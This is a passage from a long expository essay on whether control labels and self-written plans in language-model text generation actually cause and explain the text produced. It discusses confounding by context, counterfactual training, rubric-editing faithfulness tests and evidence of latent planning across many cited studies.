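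Comparing what a system writes under different labels supports the third premise. Adewoyin and colleagues gave RSTGen the opening "It would be" and the key phrases "good mouse alternative" and "none", and changed only the relations. Under "Contrast" it continued with "but none of them are as good as a good one". With "Condition" among the relations, the second clause became "if none of them were good", and with "Explanation" it began with "because". The sentences are odd, but each has the relation given in its label. The chatbot's table also fits this premise, since a reply that changes the topic should introduce new words.

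However, the labels' names are only as reliable as the labelling of the training data. Vijjini and colleagues found that their automatic labels matched human ones for the same pairs of characters in only 59 percent of cases, when judging whether the relationship was positive, neutral or negative. A model trained on such labels may learn a meaning of "negative" that differs from the reader's.

Whether a label answers the reader's question depends partly on the reader, so the ratings Yin and colleagues collected are relevant. They can show whether a stated intent would satisfy people as an answer if it influenced the next sentence, but not whether it had that influence.

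### Why this kind of sentence and not another

The label "rivals" can explain why the program wrote about hostility rather than friendship, but it hardly explains why Mara tore down a page rather than slamming a door. Such an explanation is contrastive, meaning it gives the reason one thing happened rather than another, as in Yin and Neubig's example of the barking dog. A control label implies a certain set of alternatives, the sentences the system would have written under its other labels, and it works best as an explanation when the reader has one of those in mind. If a client wonders why PsyProbe asked a question instead of giving advice, the code "Open Question" is a relevant answer, provided that the code did influence the reply.

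*Discursive Circuits* (2025) kept the first part of a short text fixed, changed only the connective linking it to the next part, and gave a language model two possible endings. Changing the connective shifted the model's prediction from one ending to the other. The study traced this shift to particular connections inside the model. For most discourse relations, about 0.2 percent of the connections were enough to reproduce around 90 percent of the behaviour under study. The connective therefore explains well why the model predicted one of the two endings over the other. But a system that writes freely has many more possible endings, and most of the differences between them have nothing to do with the connective.

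### How much of a sentence a label can account for

There is a limit to how much a label from a short list can explain. Suppose a system has eight labels and, in a given context, is equally likely to pick any of them. For someone who does not know the label, the probability of a sentence is the average of its probabilities under all eight. Even if the sentence is impossible under seven of them, this average is still an eighth of its probability under the remaining one. Learning the label can therefore make the sentence at most eight times as probable, a gain of

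log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

Suppose the sentence has 20 words and each has, on average, a one-in-eight chance of following the words before it. Each word then carries 3 bits, and the sentence carries 60. The label accounts for at most 3 of the 60 bits, or 5 percent. The rest depends on the context, the model's general knowledge of language and, if the program picks words at random, chance.

PsyProbe has eight codes but picks two for each reply. Its rules allow 52 ordered pairs, which raises the limit to 5.7 bits. The detailed plan it builds from the codes can carry much more information.

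Labels usually carry less information than the limit because systems don't pick them equally often. A label chosen from seven dialogue acts could carry up to 2.8 bits. But in the conversations that Xu and colleagues had labelled by hand, 55.8 percent of the utterances were statements that kept to the topic, and the frequencies of all seven acts give an average of 2.0 bits. The reader can also often guess the act from the conversation, for example when someone has just asked a question, and then the label adds even less information.

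Giving the generator more than a label can avoid this limit. Pang and Wu (2021), in *Latent Space Energy-Based Model of Symbol-Vector Coupling for Text Generation and Classification*, point out that a system with only a fixed set of categories may express less. Their model links each category to lists of continuous numbers and generates the text from one of those lists. Once the list is known, the category provides no further information about the text. The list can carry far more than 3 bits, but only the category has a name that a reader would understand.

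The intents in SWI are free text, so they can also carry more information. A ten-word intent, at 3 bits a word, could account for up to half of the 60-bit sentence. But accounting for a higher share does not always make an intent a better explanation. An intent that repeated the sentence word for word would account for all 60 bits without explaining any of it.

A label that accounts for a small share of a sentence can still be important, because the few bits it provides may be the ones the reader cares about. In the earlier example, "rivals" made the odds of "tore" against "smiled" eight times higher, which changed which word was more likely. That shift is also 3 bits, and it decides whether the scene is hostile or friendly. The 3-bit limit also applies only when knowing the label is compared with not knowing it. A sentence could be a million times more probable under "rivals" than under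 "friends", and the label would then explain almost all of that contrast while accounting for only a small part of the sentence.

### Why the selector picked the label

Even if "rivals" explains why Mara tore down the page, a reader can ask why the selector picked "rivals". In RELIST, the selector is a neural network, and no label explains its choice. A critic could therefore object that the system has only replaced an unexplained choice by the writer with an unexplained choice by the selector.

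Adding another explanation does not remove the problem. PsyProbe writes a short rationale for the first code it picks, but the rationale is also generated text, and we would need to know whether it influenced the choice of code. The system in *Following the TRACE* looks up similar past conversations before it picks a strategy. A reader could inspect those conversations but would still not know how the system weighed them.

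An explanation can be true without being complete. If an investigator traces a fire to a faulty cable, the cable explains the fire even if nobody finds out why it was faulty. Likewise, the label can explain the torn page even if the selector's choice remains unexplained.

A partial explanation can also help developers find a fault. Suppose a counselling system gives advice to someone who only wanted to be heard. If the label is "Advise", the selector picked a poor label, but if it is "Simple Reflection", the label was suitable and the writer did not follow it.

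However, people should not read more into a label than it contains. Xu and colleagues say their chatbot switches topics to continue the conversation, but the label covers only the switch, not the purpose. The purpose has some basis for the chatbot with additional training, because that training rewarded long conversations. After it, the share of simulated conversations with at least one change of topic rose from 65.4 to 94.4 percent. But Xu and colleagues give the same explanation for the earlier version, which had only learned to imitate human conversations. Its label may still explain why a reply changed the topic, but nothing in its training rewarded it for keeping the conversation going.

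## Whether the text depends on the label or on the context

The second premise is that the sentence depends on the label when the context stays the same. Frequent agreement between a system's labels and its sentences does not establish this, because both may follow from the context. Suppose Mara has just caught Tobias copying her job application. A selector that reads this scene will probably pick "rivals", and a writer that reads it will probably produce something hostile. The label and the sentence will then agree even if the label has no effect on what the writer produces.

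Statisticians call the scene a confounder because it influences both the label and the sentence. This makes the two occur together whether or not the label affects the sentence.

### Observing a label and setting it

Hu and Li (2022), in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, separate two quantities that are easy to mix up. One is p(x | a), the probability of a text x in cases where the label happens to be a. The other is p(x | do(a)), the probability of x when someone sets the label to a regardless of the context. If z stands for the context, both are averages over all contexts:

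p(x | a) = Σ p(x | a, z) · p(z | a)

p(x | do(a)) = Σ p(x | a, z) · p(z)

Only the last factor differs. Seeing the label "rivals" is evidence about the scene, so scenes in which that label is common count for more in the average. Setting the label leaves the mix of scenes unchanged. If someone assigns labels at random, seeing one gives no information about the context, so the two quantities are equal.

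They can otherwise be very different. Suppose that half of all contexts favour a contrast. In these, the selector picks the label "contrast" with probability 0.9, and the writer produces a contrast with probability 0.9, independently of the label. In the other half, both probabilities are 0.1. In both kinds of context, label and text agree with probability 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82, so a reader who checks the output will find that the labels fit 82 percent of the time.

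The label also seems to make a large difference. Nine in ten sentences with the label "contrast" come from contexts that favour a contrast, so 82 percent of them contain one. Without that label, only 18 percent do. But if someone sets the label to "contrast" in every context, the share of sentences with a contrast is

0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.5,

and it is also 0.5 if they remove the label everywhere. The apparent effect of 64 percentage points is really zero.

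### How much the context already settles

The context often makes the label almost redundant. Stevens-Guille, Maskharashvili and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Discourse Connectives with Pre-trained Language Models*, trained the language model BART on *Wall Street Journal* passages in which annotators had marked the relation between two parts of the text. BART received both parts and had to supply the connective between them, such as "and" or "but", or leave it out if the journalist had used none.

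BART matched the journalist's choice in 67 to 71 percent of cases without the relation in its input, and in 79 to 81.5 percent when the input named the exact relation. Always using the most common connective for the relation, regardless of the text, matched only 34 percent. The text therefore predicted the choice much better than the label did, and a connective that fits its label is weak evidence that the label led to it. However, BART's input included both parts of the passage. A writer that has not yet produced the second part has less context, so the label could matter more in that case.

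Some contexts allow several plausible continuations. *DISCOSENSE* (Bhargava and Ng, 2022), a test of common-sense reasoning, gives the sentence "Our waitress was very nice, but she kept on forgetting my stuff." and four continuations. The sensible one after "For example" is that she took forever to bring the beer and fries, while after "However" it is that she remembered the garlic butter. If a reader ignores the connective, all four may seem plausible. In such a context, a label that names the relation could substantially affect which continuation a model chooses, provided the model uses the label.

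### Setting the label for headlines, reviews and advertisements

Chai, Pryzant and colleagues (2022), in *FAST*, tested how far a model uses such labels when the context favours something else. They worked on three tasks, each with its own source of labels:

- **Headlines for news articles.** The label was "short" or "long", with the dividing line at 55 characters.
- **The next sentence of a meta-review**, which sums up the reviews of a paper submitted to a conference. There were nine labels, including "strength", "weakness" and "decision". People had labelled every sentence by hand.
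- **Search advertisements for web pages.** There were nine labels here too, including "price", "location" and "call to action". A classifier trained on 5,735 hand-labelled advertisements assigned them to several million more.

Chai and colleagues first trained another classifier to guess the label from the context alone. In all three tasks, it did better than always guessing the most common label. Longer articles tended to have longer headlines, and words such as "usa today" also pointed to a long one. In meta-reviews, a strength often came before a weakness, and favourable reviews made a strength more likely. Travel advertisers preferred to mention a location, while vehicle advertisers preferred a call to action.

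They then trained a small version of BART with the label in front of the context, much as in CTRL. For each test context, the model generated one text under every label. Only some of these labels matched the text a person had originally written for that context.

| | Headlines | Meta-reviews | Search ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label guessed correctly from context alone | 73% | 33% | 36% |
| Always guessing the most common label | 64% | 13% | 23% |
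| Control accuracy, label matches the original | 89.6% | 90% | 76% |
| Control accuracy, label differs from the original | 64.1% | 75% | 65% |

Switching to the other label reduced the share of headlines in the original's length category from 89.6 to 35.9 percent, an effect of almost 54 points. The resulting success rate of 64.1 percent should be compared with 10.4 percent, rather than with the 50 percent a coin toss would give. If BART had ignored the label, it would have written the same headline for an article under both labels, so a success rate of 89.6 percent with the matching label would have meant 10.4 percent with the other.

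The context also mattered. If the label alone had determined the length, the two success rates would have been equal. When the label asked for the opposite of the original headline's category, BART still wrote a headline in the original's category for 35.9 percent of the articles. When the label matched the original's category, BART missed that category for only 10.4 percent. So for at least 25.5 percent of the articles, the headline fell into the original's category under both labels. If a headline in this group was labeled "short" and was short, the label does not explain why it was short rather than long, because it would have been short under "long" too. The ordinary success rate of 89.6 percent includes both these headlines and those that did depend on the label.

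Even then, the label may have changed the wording. One article was about an earthquake-warning app that had stayed silent. Under "long", BART wrote "Did Los Angeles' ShakeAlertLA smartphone app fail to provide earthquake early warning?" Under "short", it wrote "Did Los Angeles' ShakeAlertLA app fail to warn of earthquakes?" The label shortened the headline, but not to 55 characters, so it counts as a failure in the test.

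We also can't tell from the success rates why the context had so much influence. BART may have learned that certain articles get long headlines, or some articles may be hard to sum up in 55 characters. The second explanation is probably not the main one, because BART's success rate over both labels was still only 78 percent on another test set, for which 103 students wrote both short and long headlines for the same articles.

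This possibility is more serious for meta-reviews, where the label "rebuttal process" means that the sentence should be about the authors' reply to their reviewers. If the context contains no such reply, the model can follow the label only by making something up. But the labels clearly had an effect in the two tasks with nine options. A model that ignored them would have succeeded with a mismatched label only about 1 percent of the time for meta-reviews and 3 percent for advertisements. Classifiers judged the output in both tasks and made some mistakes, but those mistakes cannot account for differences this large.

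### Two ways to weaken the influence of context

Chai and colleagues attribute the problem to the training data. If technical articles nearly always have long headlines, the model can learn to base a headline's length partly on the article. They tried two remedies, both meant to make the label harder to predict from the context.

One method was to resample the training data. A classifier estimates each example's propensity score, the probability of its label given its context, and the example is sampled with a weight of 1 divided by that score. Suppose 80 of 100 technical articles have long headlines and 20 have short ones. Each article with a long headline gets a weight of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, and each with a short headline gets 1 / 0.2 = 5. Both groups then have a total weight of 100, so short and long headlines are equally common for such articles in the resampled data.

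The other remedy, which gives *FAST* its name (feedback aware self-training), adds counterfactual examples, meaning texts that the original data might have contained if the label had been different:

1. Train a model on the original data in the usual way.
2. Have it write a new text for each context under every label except the original one.
3. Use a classifier or a rule to check the new texts, and discard those that don't show the attribute their label names.
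4. Train the model again on the original data and the remaining new texts.

This table gives the control accuracy over all labels. The headline figures come from the articles with headlines by students.

| Training data | Headlines | Meta-reviews | Search ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.0% | 76.5% | 68.1% |
| Resampled | 79.0% | 71.2% | 70.1% |
| With counterfactual examples | 82.5% | 87.1% | 80.5% |

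The counterfactual examples helped in every task without making the texts less similar to human-written ones. In one case, where a paper's reviews were favourable but the label was "weakness", the model trained on the original data wrote about a strength, while the model trained with counterfactual examples wrote about a weakness. Human judges found that more advertisements matched their labels, though the share rose only from 52.1 to 58.4 percent.

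Step 3 removed between 25 and 40 percent of the new texts, depending on the task. When Chai and colleagues skipped it, control accuracy fell by 7 to 12 points, and for headlines it fell below the accuracy of the model trained on the original data.

These gains do not prove that confounding caused all of the original problem. In two of the tasks, resampling removed more of the link between context and label than counterfactual examples did. On the headline training data, a classifier could guess the label from the article 80 percent of the time originally, 59 percent with counterfactual examples, and 52 percent after resampling. Yet resampling improved control much less. The counterfactual method also gives the model many more texts that have been checked to follow their labels, and this may help whether or not the context predicts the label.

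Resampling repeats rare examples, which the model may memorise, so Chai and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that better isolates the effect of the link between article and label. They trained one model on 10,000 different headlines picked according to the same weights, and another on 10,000 picked at random. Control accuracy was 74.2 percent for the weighted selection and 71.9 percent for the random one. Weakening the link therefore made the label slightly more effective, even with equal amounts of data and no repeats.

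Making a text depend more on its label does not always improve it. Chai and colleagues warn that a model forced to follow an unsuitable label, such as "rebuttal process" where there was no rebuttal, may write something untrue.

### Newer models

Models now follow many simple instructions almost every time. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) tested seven models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, and found that each complied with a request for positive language in more than 99 percent of cases, as judged by another model. Like the 89.6 percent for headlines, this success rate doesn't measure how much the request contributed, because models may write in positive language most of the time anyway.

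Length requests are more informative when researchers vary them for the same source. *BeLLMan* (2025) did this by having models summarise 100 research papers at requested lengths from 100 to 1,000 words. The summaries grew with the requested length, and larger models generally came closer to it, with GPT-4o the closest. But context still matters, since *LIFEBench* (2025) found that models were generally unreliable at following length instructions and that results varied with task type, language and input length.

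The same is true of style. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), models could vary formality or assertiveness well on its own, but less well when a second attribute was involved. Attributes conflicted more in arguments and structured texts than in stories.

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) tested requests that run against the usual patterns of language. They asked models to rewrite texts, then measured the reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length of the results, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was the distance between the requested values and those of the rewritten text.

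Texts that are hard to read are usually also formal. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters had a median error of 0.404 when a request followed this pattern (for example, harder to read and more formal) and 0.535 when it went against it (for example, harder to read but less formal). GPT, Deepseek and Qwen models showed similar differences. Picking the values at random gave an error of 0.770 over the whole test, so the instructions had a real effect, but a smaller one when the requested combination was unusual. However, this is a conflict between two requested attributes, and the original text need not favour either. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

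Further training can reduce the difference. Chang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to make smaller errors and measured its side effects, meaning the share of the change in a text that went in directions nobody had requested. Before the training, side effects were 0.216 for requests that followed the usual pattern and 0.330 for those that went against it. Afterwards they were 0.322 and 0.317. The gap almost disappeared, but mainly because side effects increased for the ordinary requests. The figures from before the training may understate side effects, since in a related test the model had returned 13 percent of the texts unchanged, which avoids side effects without doing what the user asked.

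Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, studied people whose opinions don't fit their background, such as a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal. They gave models with 7 or 8 billion parameters a person's backstory and asked for that person's answers to survey questions. The models often gave the typical answer instead and got only 27 to 29 percent right. This is weak evidence that they ignored their instructions, because a backstory that makes an opinion unlikely may give a model no reason to choose it.

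*From Black Box to Controller* (2026) compares methods for steering a model towards positive text, and its tests with negative openings put label and context in more direct conflict. The best existing method produced positive text 94.57 percent of the time on neutral openings, but the best result on negative openings was 57.26 percent. The methods used models of different sizes, so these figures don't reliably show which method is better, but they do show how much a success rate can depend on the openings tested.

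The paper's own method, NeuroSteer, amplifies features inside the model and reached about 99.2 percent on both kinds of opening. At that strength, the text had a perplexity of 125.80, compared with 29.28 for GPT-2 without steering. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model, and a higher value usually means less fluent writing. The label could therefore override a negative opening almost completely, but the text was much less natural.

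## Whether a label the model writes for itself guides what follows

In the tests on headlines, reviews and advertisements, researchers set the labels. When a system picks its own label, the label and the text both depend on the same context. The question is then how much of the context's influence on the text passes through the label.

### Two routes from the input to the text

The input can influence the text by two routes:

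- input → label → text
- input → text

Statisticians call the label on the first route a mediator. The second route exists because the writer normally receives the context as well as the label.

Suppose a story has reached either a peaceful scene or one in which Tobias sabotages Mara's work, and that the next sentence is hostile with these probabilities:

| | Label "friends" | Label "rivals" |
|---|---|---|
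| Peaceful scene | 10% | 30% |
| Sabotage scene | 70% | 90% |

The selector always picks "friends" for the peaceful scene and "rivals" for the sabotage. Replacing the peaceful scene with the sabotage therefore also changes the label, and the probability of a hostile sentence rises from 10 to 90 percent. Changing the scene but keeping the label "friends" raises the probability to 70 percent, so 60 points come directly from the scene. Changing only the label raises it to 30 percent, so 20 points come through the label. The two effects add up to the total of 80 here, but they need not, because a label can matter more in one scene than in another. The program's ordinary output contains only the 10 and 90 percent cases, so finding the other two figures requires changing the label the selector picked.

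When one model writes both the label and the sentence, its internal state may already favour a hostile sentence before it writes the label "rivals", and that state may then lead to both. The label then reflects a choice the model has already made. It may still guide the sentence, because the label becomes part of the input for every later word.

Swapping the label and removing it can give different results. If the label only describes a choice the model has already made, neither should change the sentence. If it also guides what the model writes next, swapping it may change the sentence, even though the model would have written much the same thing without a label.

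### Editing rubrics and checklists

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) measured how far models rely on intermediate steps they write themselves. They used tasks in which the intermediate step implies exactly one answer. In one task, a model grades a student's chemistry answer by first marking six to eight rubric items as true or false. Each item carries a fixed number of points, so the true-or-false marks determine the grade. If someone flips an item, only one new grade is correct.

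The other three tasks work the same way. To check a claim, the model answers a few yes-or-no questions that together determine the verdict. To check a statement about a table, it writes a database query. To predict what a short computer program will output, it writes down the value of each variable step by step.

Somov and colleagues let each of 12 models write its intermediate step and its answer. They then edited the step, left the original input in place, and had the model answer again. They report two scores:

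- **F_ID**, the share of cases in which the model's first answer matches what its own intermediate step implies.
- **F_Strong**, the share of cases in which the first answer matches the original step and the second answer also matches the edited step.

A high F_ID shows only that the step and the answer agree, which could happen if the model derived both from the input. The gap between the scores shows how often this agreement is lost after an edit. The gap averaged about 18 to 23 points on three of the tasks and about 7 on the table task.

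The gap can exaggerate the problem, however, because F_Strong requires the model to succeed twice. Imagine a model that always relies on its rubric but makes a random mistake in adding up the points one time in five. Its F_ID would be 80 percent and its F_Strong 64 percent, a gap of 16 points, even though it never bypassed the rubric. It is therefore useful to look at consistency before and after the edit separately. These are averages of the published figures for the 12 models:

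| Task | Answer matches the original step | Answer matches the edited step |
|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 63% | 58% |
| Checking claims | 70% | 55% |
| Checking statements about tables | 29% | 48% |
| Predicting program output | 46% | 30% |

Consistency hardly fell for grading and rose for tables, so ordinary mistakes may account for much of the gap in those two tasks. They are a less likely explanation for the other two. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, gave the output implied by its own trace of a program 74 percent of the time, but the output implied by an edited trace only 17 percent of the time. It probably worked out the output from the program itself, which was still in its input. Part of the drop may also be because continuing from an altered value is harder than finishing an intact trace.

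The direct route seems to matter most when the model can do the task without the intermediate step. Models judged 82 percent of the claims correctly, on average, without a checklist. They graded only 27 percent of the chemistry answers correctly without a rubric, and the strongest models had gaps of only about 6 to 13 points on that task.

The direction of the edit also mattered. Corrections replaced a mistaken step with the right one, while counterfactual edits changed a correct step so that it implied a different answer. Most models followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections, so changing a right answer was easier than fixing a wrong one. However, corrections are possible only where the model has already made a mistake, and those cases may be harder in general.

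If the same is true of control labels, choosing a better label may not improve a bad reply, even if swapping the label can make a good reply worse. For example, a counsellor who changes the label from "Advise" to "Simple Reflection" might still get advice.

Somov and colleagues tried three ways of making models follow the edited step. In the first, the model passed its rubric, checklist, query or trace to an external program, which calculated the answer. The gap fell below 3 points for most combinations of model and task. They conclude that models often fail because the calculation is difficult, although for program output they attribute the failures to models skipping the trace and working from the code. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, because the external program does the calculation for the model and also prevents it from bypassing the step, since the answer depends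 only on what the model passes on.

Stronger instructions had mixed results. Telling an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to treat the intermediate step as the ultimate truth raised its F_Strong from 52 to 63 percent for grading but lowered it from 31 to 21 percent for claims.

The third method was preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. In each pair, the better answer followed the edited step and the worse one kept the original conclusion. This raised the same model's F_Strong to 73 percent for grading. For claims, the training raised the model's accuracy from 63 to 92 percent but did not make it rely more on its checklist, since F_Strong stayed at about 30 percent.

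These experiments tested structured decisions, not labelled prose. F_Strong cannot be calculated for Mara's story because the label "rivals" does not imply one correct sentence in the way that a flipped rubric item implies one grade. The nearest equivalent would be to measure how much swapping the label changes the probability of a hostile sentence. But in labelled prose too, a model's output can agree with its own intermediate text without depending on it. The results also suggest that a self-written label will matter less the more easily the model can do without it.

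### Replacing a plan with one for another problem

A second experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Knowing What to Solve Before How*, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained models to write a "preplan", a short analysis of a mathematics problem, before planning and carrying out a solution. The preplan lists the type of problem, the tools that may help and the mistakes to avoid, but contains no calculations. For an equation such as 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0, the model might note that every term has the same degree, which makes factoring a good approach.

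To see whether the models used their preplans, Wang and Zhang replaced them and let the models write the rest. Each model solved every problem 16 times, and its most common answer counted. These are the percentages of correct answers for three of the four models:

| Preplan | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 97.2 | 84.8 | 65.8 |
| Its own, with the sentences reordered | 96.4 | 82.6 | 57.8 |
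| Generic text without content | 94.2 | 80.2 | 59.4 |
| Written for another problem | 46.8 | 27.8 | 37.0 |

Replacing the preplan with one written for another problem lowered Qwen3-4B's score by about 50 points, so the model was not ignoring the preplan. Wang and Zhang use generic text as a placebo to check that the loss comes from the wrong preplan's content and not merely from replacing the original. This check is useful but incomplete, because a preplan for another problem contradicts the question and generic text does not. Some of the loss may therefore come from the contradiction, not from the model following the wrong advice.

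The placebo also shows that the right preplan added little. Qwen3-4B lost only 3 points when it received no analysis, so it could usually reach the correct answer without one. Its own preplan may still have decided which method it used, since a score for correct answers would not show a switch from one valid method to another. Reordering the preplan's sentences lowered Llama's score slightly more than removing the content altogether, which complicates the claim that the models relied on the preplan's information and not on its wording.

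Both sets of results can be true, partly because the models were trained differently. Wang and Zhang rewarded their model when its plan followed the preplan, as scored by another language model. A strong plan that ignored the preplan got a lower score. The models in *Breaking the Chain* had no such training in the main test, but preference training made them follow edited steps more often in some tasks.

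The two tests also measure different things. A model passes the rubric test only if it gives the one answer that the edited rubric implies, and the edit may change only one item. The preplan test replaces the whole preplan and counts any drop in accuracy as evidence of influence. A model that uses both the question and the preplan could easily do badly on the rubric test and show a large effect on the preplan test. Even with a preplan for the wrong problem, Qwen3-4B got almost half the answers right, which it could hardly have done without using the question directly.

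A self-written label could work in the same way. Swapping "friends" for "rivals" might turn a wedding scene hostile, which would show that the label can affect the text. But deleting "friends" might change nothing because the scene was already friendly, so the swap would not show that the label was needed in the original case.

Some image generators also write a plan before they draw. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, replaced these plans while keeping everything else the same. Their prompts described an object without naming it, and a second model scored each image from 0 to 2. For the generator BAGEL, images averaged 0.87 with no plan, 0.82 with filler as long as the plan, 1.07 with only the name the generator gave the object, and 1.27 with the generator's full plan. A description of about 30 words from an unrelated language model did nearly as well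 as the full plan, with a paired difference of 0.04. The plan therefore helped mainly by identifying what to draw.

In another system, the image renderer could read only the first 77 tokens of its input. Cutting the plans to that length left 272 of 286 images byte-for-byte identical. Any plan text past that limit came before the image but could not have affected it.

These results concern image renderers. Some receive the plan through a separate text encoder, while BAGEL has it directly in its context, but all of them use it to generate a picture rather than more text. The figures therefore don't measure how much a language model would use a label it writes for itself.

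### Choices that come before the label

The first premise in the case for labels was that the system fixed the label before it wrote the sentence. A model's internal state can favour a later word before the model writes an earlier one, so the order of the words on the page doesn't show that the label was fixed first.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) had models continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so the right article depends on a noun the model has not yet written. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, internal features associated with "accountant" were already active before the model wrote the article, and they raised the probability of "an".

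To check that the features had this effect, Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero, which made "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly preferred "a", they multiplied the features by five, which made "an" more likely. Only the largest of the five models they analysed this way reliably chose "an" when it was correct. The two smallest always chose "a".

A model writes "an" before "accountant" because its internal state already favours "accountant". It could likewise write the label "rivals" because its state already favours a hostile sentence. Once written, "an" also affects what follows by making "bookkeeper" an unlikely next word. A label the model writes for itself could similarly both reflect the sentence the model already favours and influence what it writes next.

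Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning by two conditions. An internal representation must cause the model to produce a particular later word or concept (forward planning), and it must shape the words in between so that they lead up to that word or concept (backward planning). Decoding a future word from the model's internal state is not enough to show planning, because the model may not use that information.

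Researchers disagree about how common such planning is over longer distances. Most of the evidence comes from rhyming couplets, as in the earlier experiment with "rabbit" and "habit". In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal states for first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, then added it to the state at one position near the end of a first line.

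Steering a model towards words with a different rhyme often changed both the rhyme at the end of the next line and the words before it. After a first line ending in "wing", one model normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When Maar and colleagues steered it towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also took unsteered second lines, removed the first line and the final word, and had the models complete them. The models still produced the intended rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the earlier words led up to it. They conclude that implicit planning is a universal mechanism, present even in models with 1 billion parameters.

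Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in Qwen-3. Steering the larger models towards a new rhyme worked about 40 percent of the time and changed the words in between. But when the models finished a line under the same steering, they produced the new rhyme about as often after the original words as after the altered ones, so the altered words had not prepared for it any better. This test is stricter than checking whether the words changed, which may explain part of the disagreement.

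Where the intervention is made also matters. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained small classifiers to predict the rhyme of a couplet's second line from a model's state at the line break, before the second line begins. The classifiers did well for the larger models from three families. Ma and Rui then replaced that state with the state from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 percent of the second lines used the new rhyme. In every other model, including one with 70 billion parameters, the replacement had almost no effect.

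Those other models depended on the last word of the first line throughout. They could refer back to that word when they needed a rhyme, without using a plan at the line break. The same explanation may apply to some of Maar and colleagues' steering results, because they often got their strongest effect by changing the state at that word.

A model's internal states can determine an article, a rhyme or a following noun ahead of time, but nobody has shown that they determine a whole sentence. Planning is also unusually easy to find in couplets. When Ma and Rui tried to predict words eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, their classifiers did no better than guessing from word frequency. Most of the models studied were fairly small, and Hanna and Ameisen found more planning as size increased, so larger models may plan further ahead.

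If a model already favours hostility before it writes a label like "rivals", the label reflects that earlier choice, even if the wording of the text is still open. This is mainly a concern when one model writes both the label and the text, because a separate writing network starts with the label already in its input.

### Reporting a choice and guiding it

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. Before each move, the model wrote out its reasoning, then chose left, right, up or down. The researchers interrupted this reasoning at many points and measured which move the model would make if it had to choose immediately.

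The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 752 of the 753 decisions where the model also explicitly stated its choice, the preference had settled before the statement, usually by several hundred tokens. The statement therefore reported an existing preference. A control label written at that point would do the same, even though it would still come before the action.

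The reasoning may still have influenced the choice. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, and each measurement included what the model had written so far. When Okcu and colleagues inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model's choice tended to follow the inserted text. Earlier reasoning could therefore guide the choice, and the later statement could report it. Okcu and colleagues tested one model on one maze with only four possible moves, so a choice between many possible sentences might settle much later.

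G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied choices a model may make before it writes anything. They gave models open-ended requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and collected 50 answers to each. A model trained to follow instructions kept returning to the same few topics, while the version without that training varied much more. This repetition alone does not show when the model chose a topic, since it could have chosen the same food each time as it wrote the first word.

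A further experiment gives better evidence of an earlier choice. G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B to answer such a request and then report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. After it answered, they replaced its stored results for the request with those from a request about another topic, such as haggis. In all eight subjects they tried, this could make the model wrongly report that someone else had written the beginning. The stored results apparently carried information about the intended topic, and the model compared its answer with them.

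G. and Lindsey also began some answers for the model with a topic it had not picked, for example with the words "Haggis is". The model then predicted the rest of the answer with less certainty than when the same words followed a request about haggis. The version without instruction training showed the opposite pattern, so the lower certainty is unlikely to be due only to the first request being vaguer. This result matters for anyone who tests a self-written label by swapping it.

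If a model was about to write the label "friends" and someone inserts "rivals" instead, the next sentence may change partly because of what "rivals" means and partly because the label conflicts with the model's earlier state. Comparing the swapped version with the original would mix these two effects. A fairer comparison would insert two labels that the model was roughly equally unlikely to write, so that both conflict with its earlier state to a similar degree.

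## Whether a label means what its name says

Swapping a label can change a sentence in a way the label's name does not suggest. Suppose changing "friends" to "rivals" moves Mara and Tobias from a kitchen to an office but leaves them as friendly as before. The sentence depends on the label, so the second premise is true. But a reader who sees "rivals" will look for hostility and overlook the office. The third premise is that a label has the effect its name describes. Whether it does depends largely on the texts from which the model learned the label.

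### How a label gets its effect

A model learns what a label means from the texts that carry it, as with CTRL's code "Diet", so the label's name has little effect. If someone swapped the labels "rivals" and "friends" throughout a new model's training data, the model would learn to write hostile scenes under "friends".

General-purpose models that receive labels in a prompt are a partial exception. They have already learned from many ordinary sentences containing the word "rivals", so the label has something close to the word's usual meaning. Further training on labelled texts can still shift that meaning.

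CTRL's code "Opinion" has a much narrower source than its name suggests. In *BOLD*, a study of bias in generated text, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) trace it to a single Reddit forum, Change My View, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They gave CTRL the first few words of Wikipedia sentences about actors and had it continue them under different codes. A classifier then judged whether each text portrayed the person positively or negatively.

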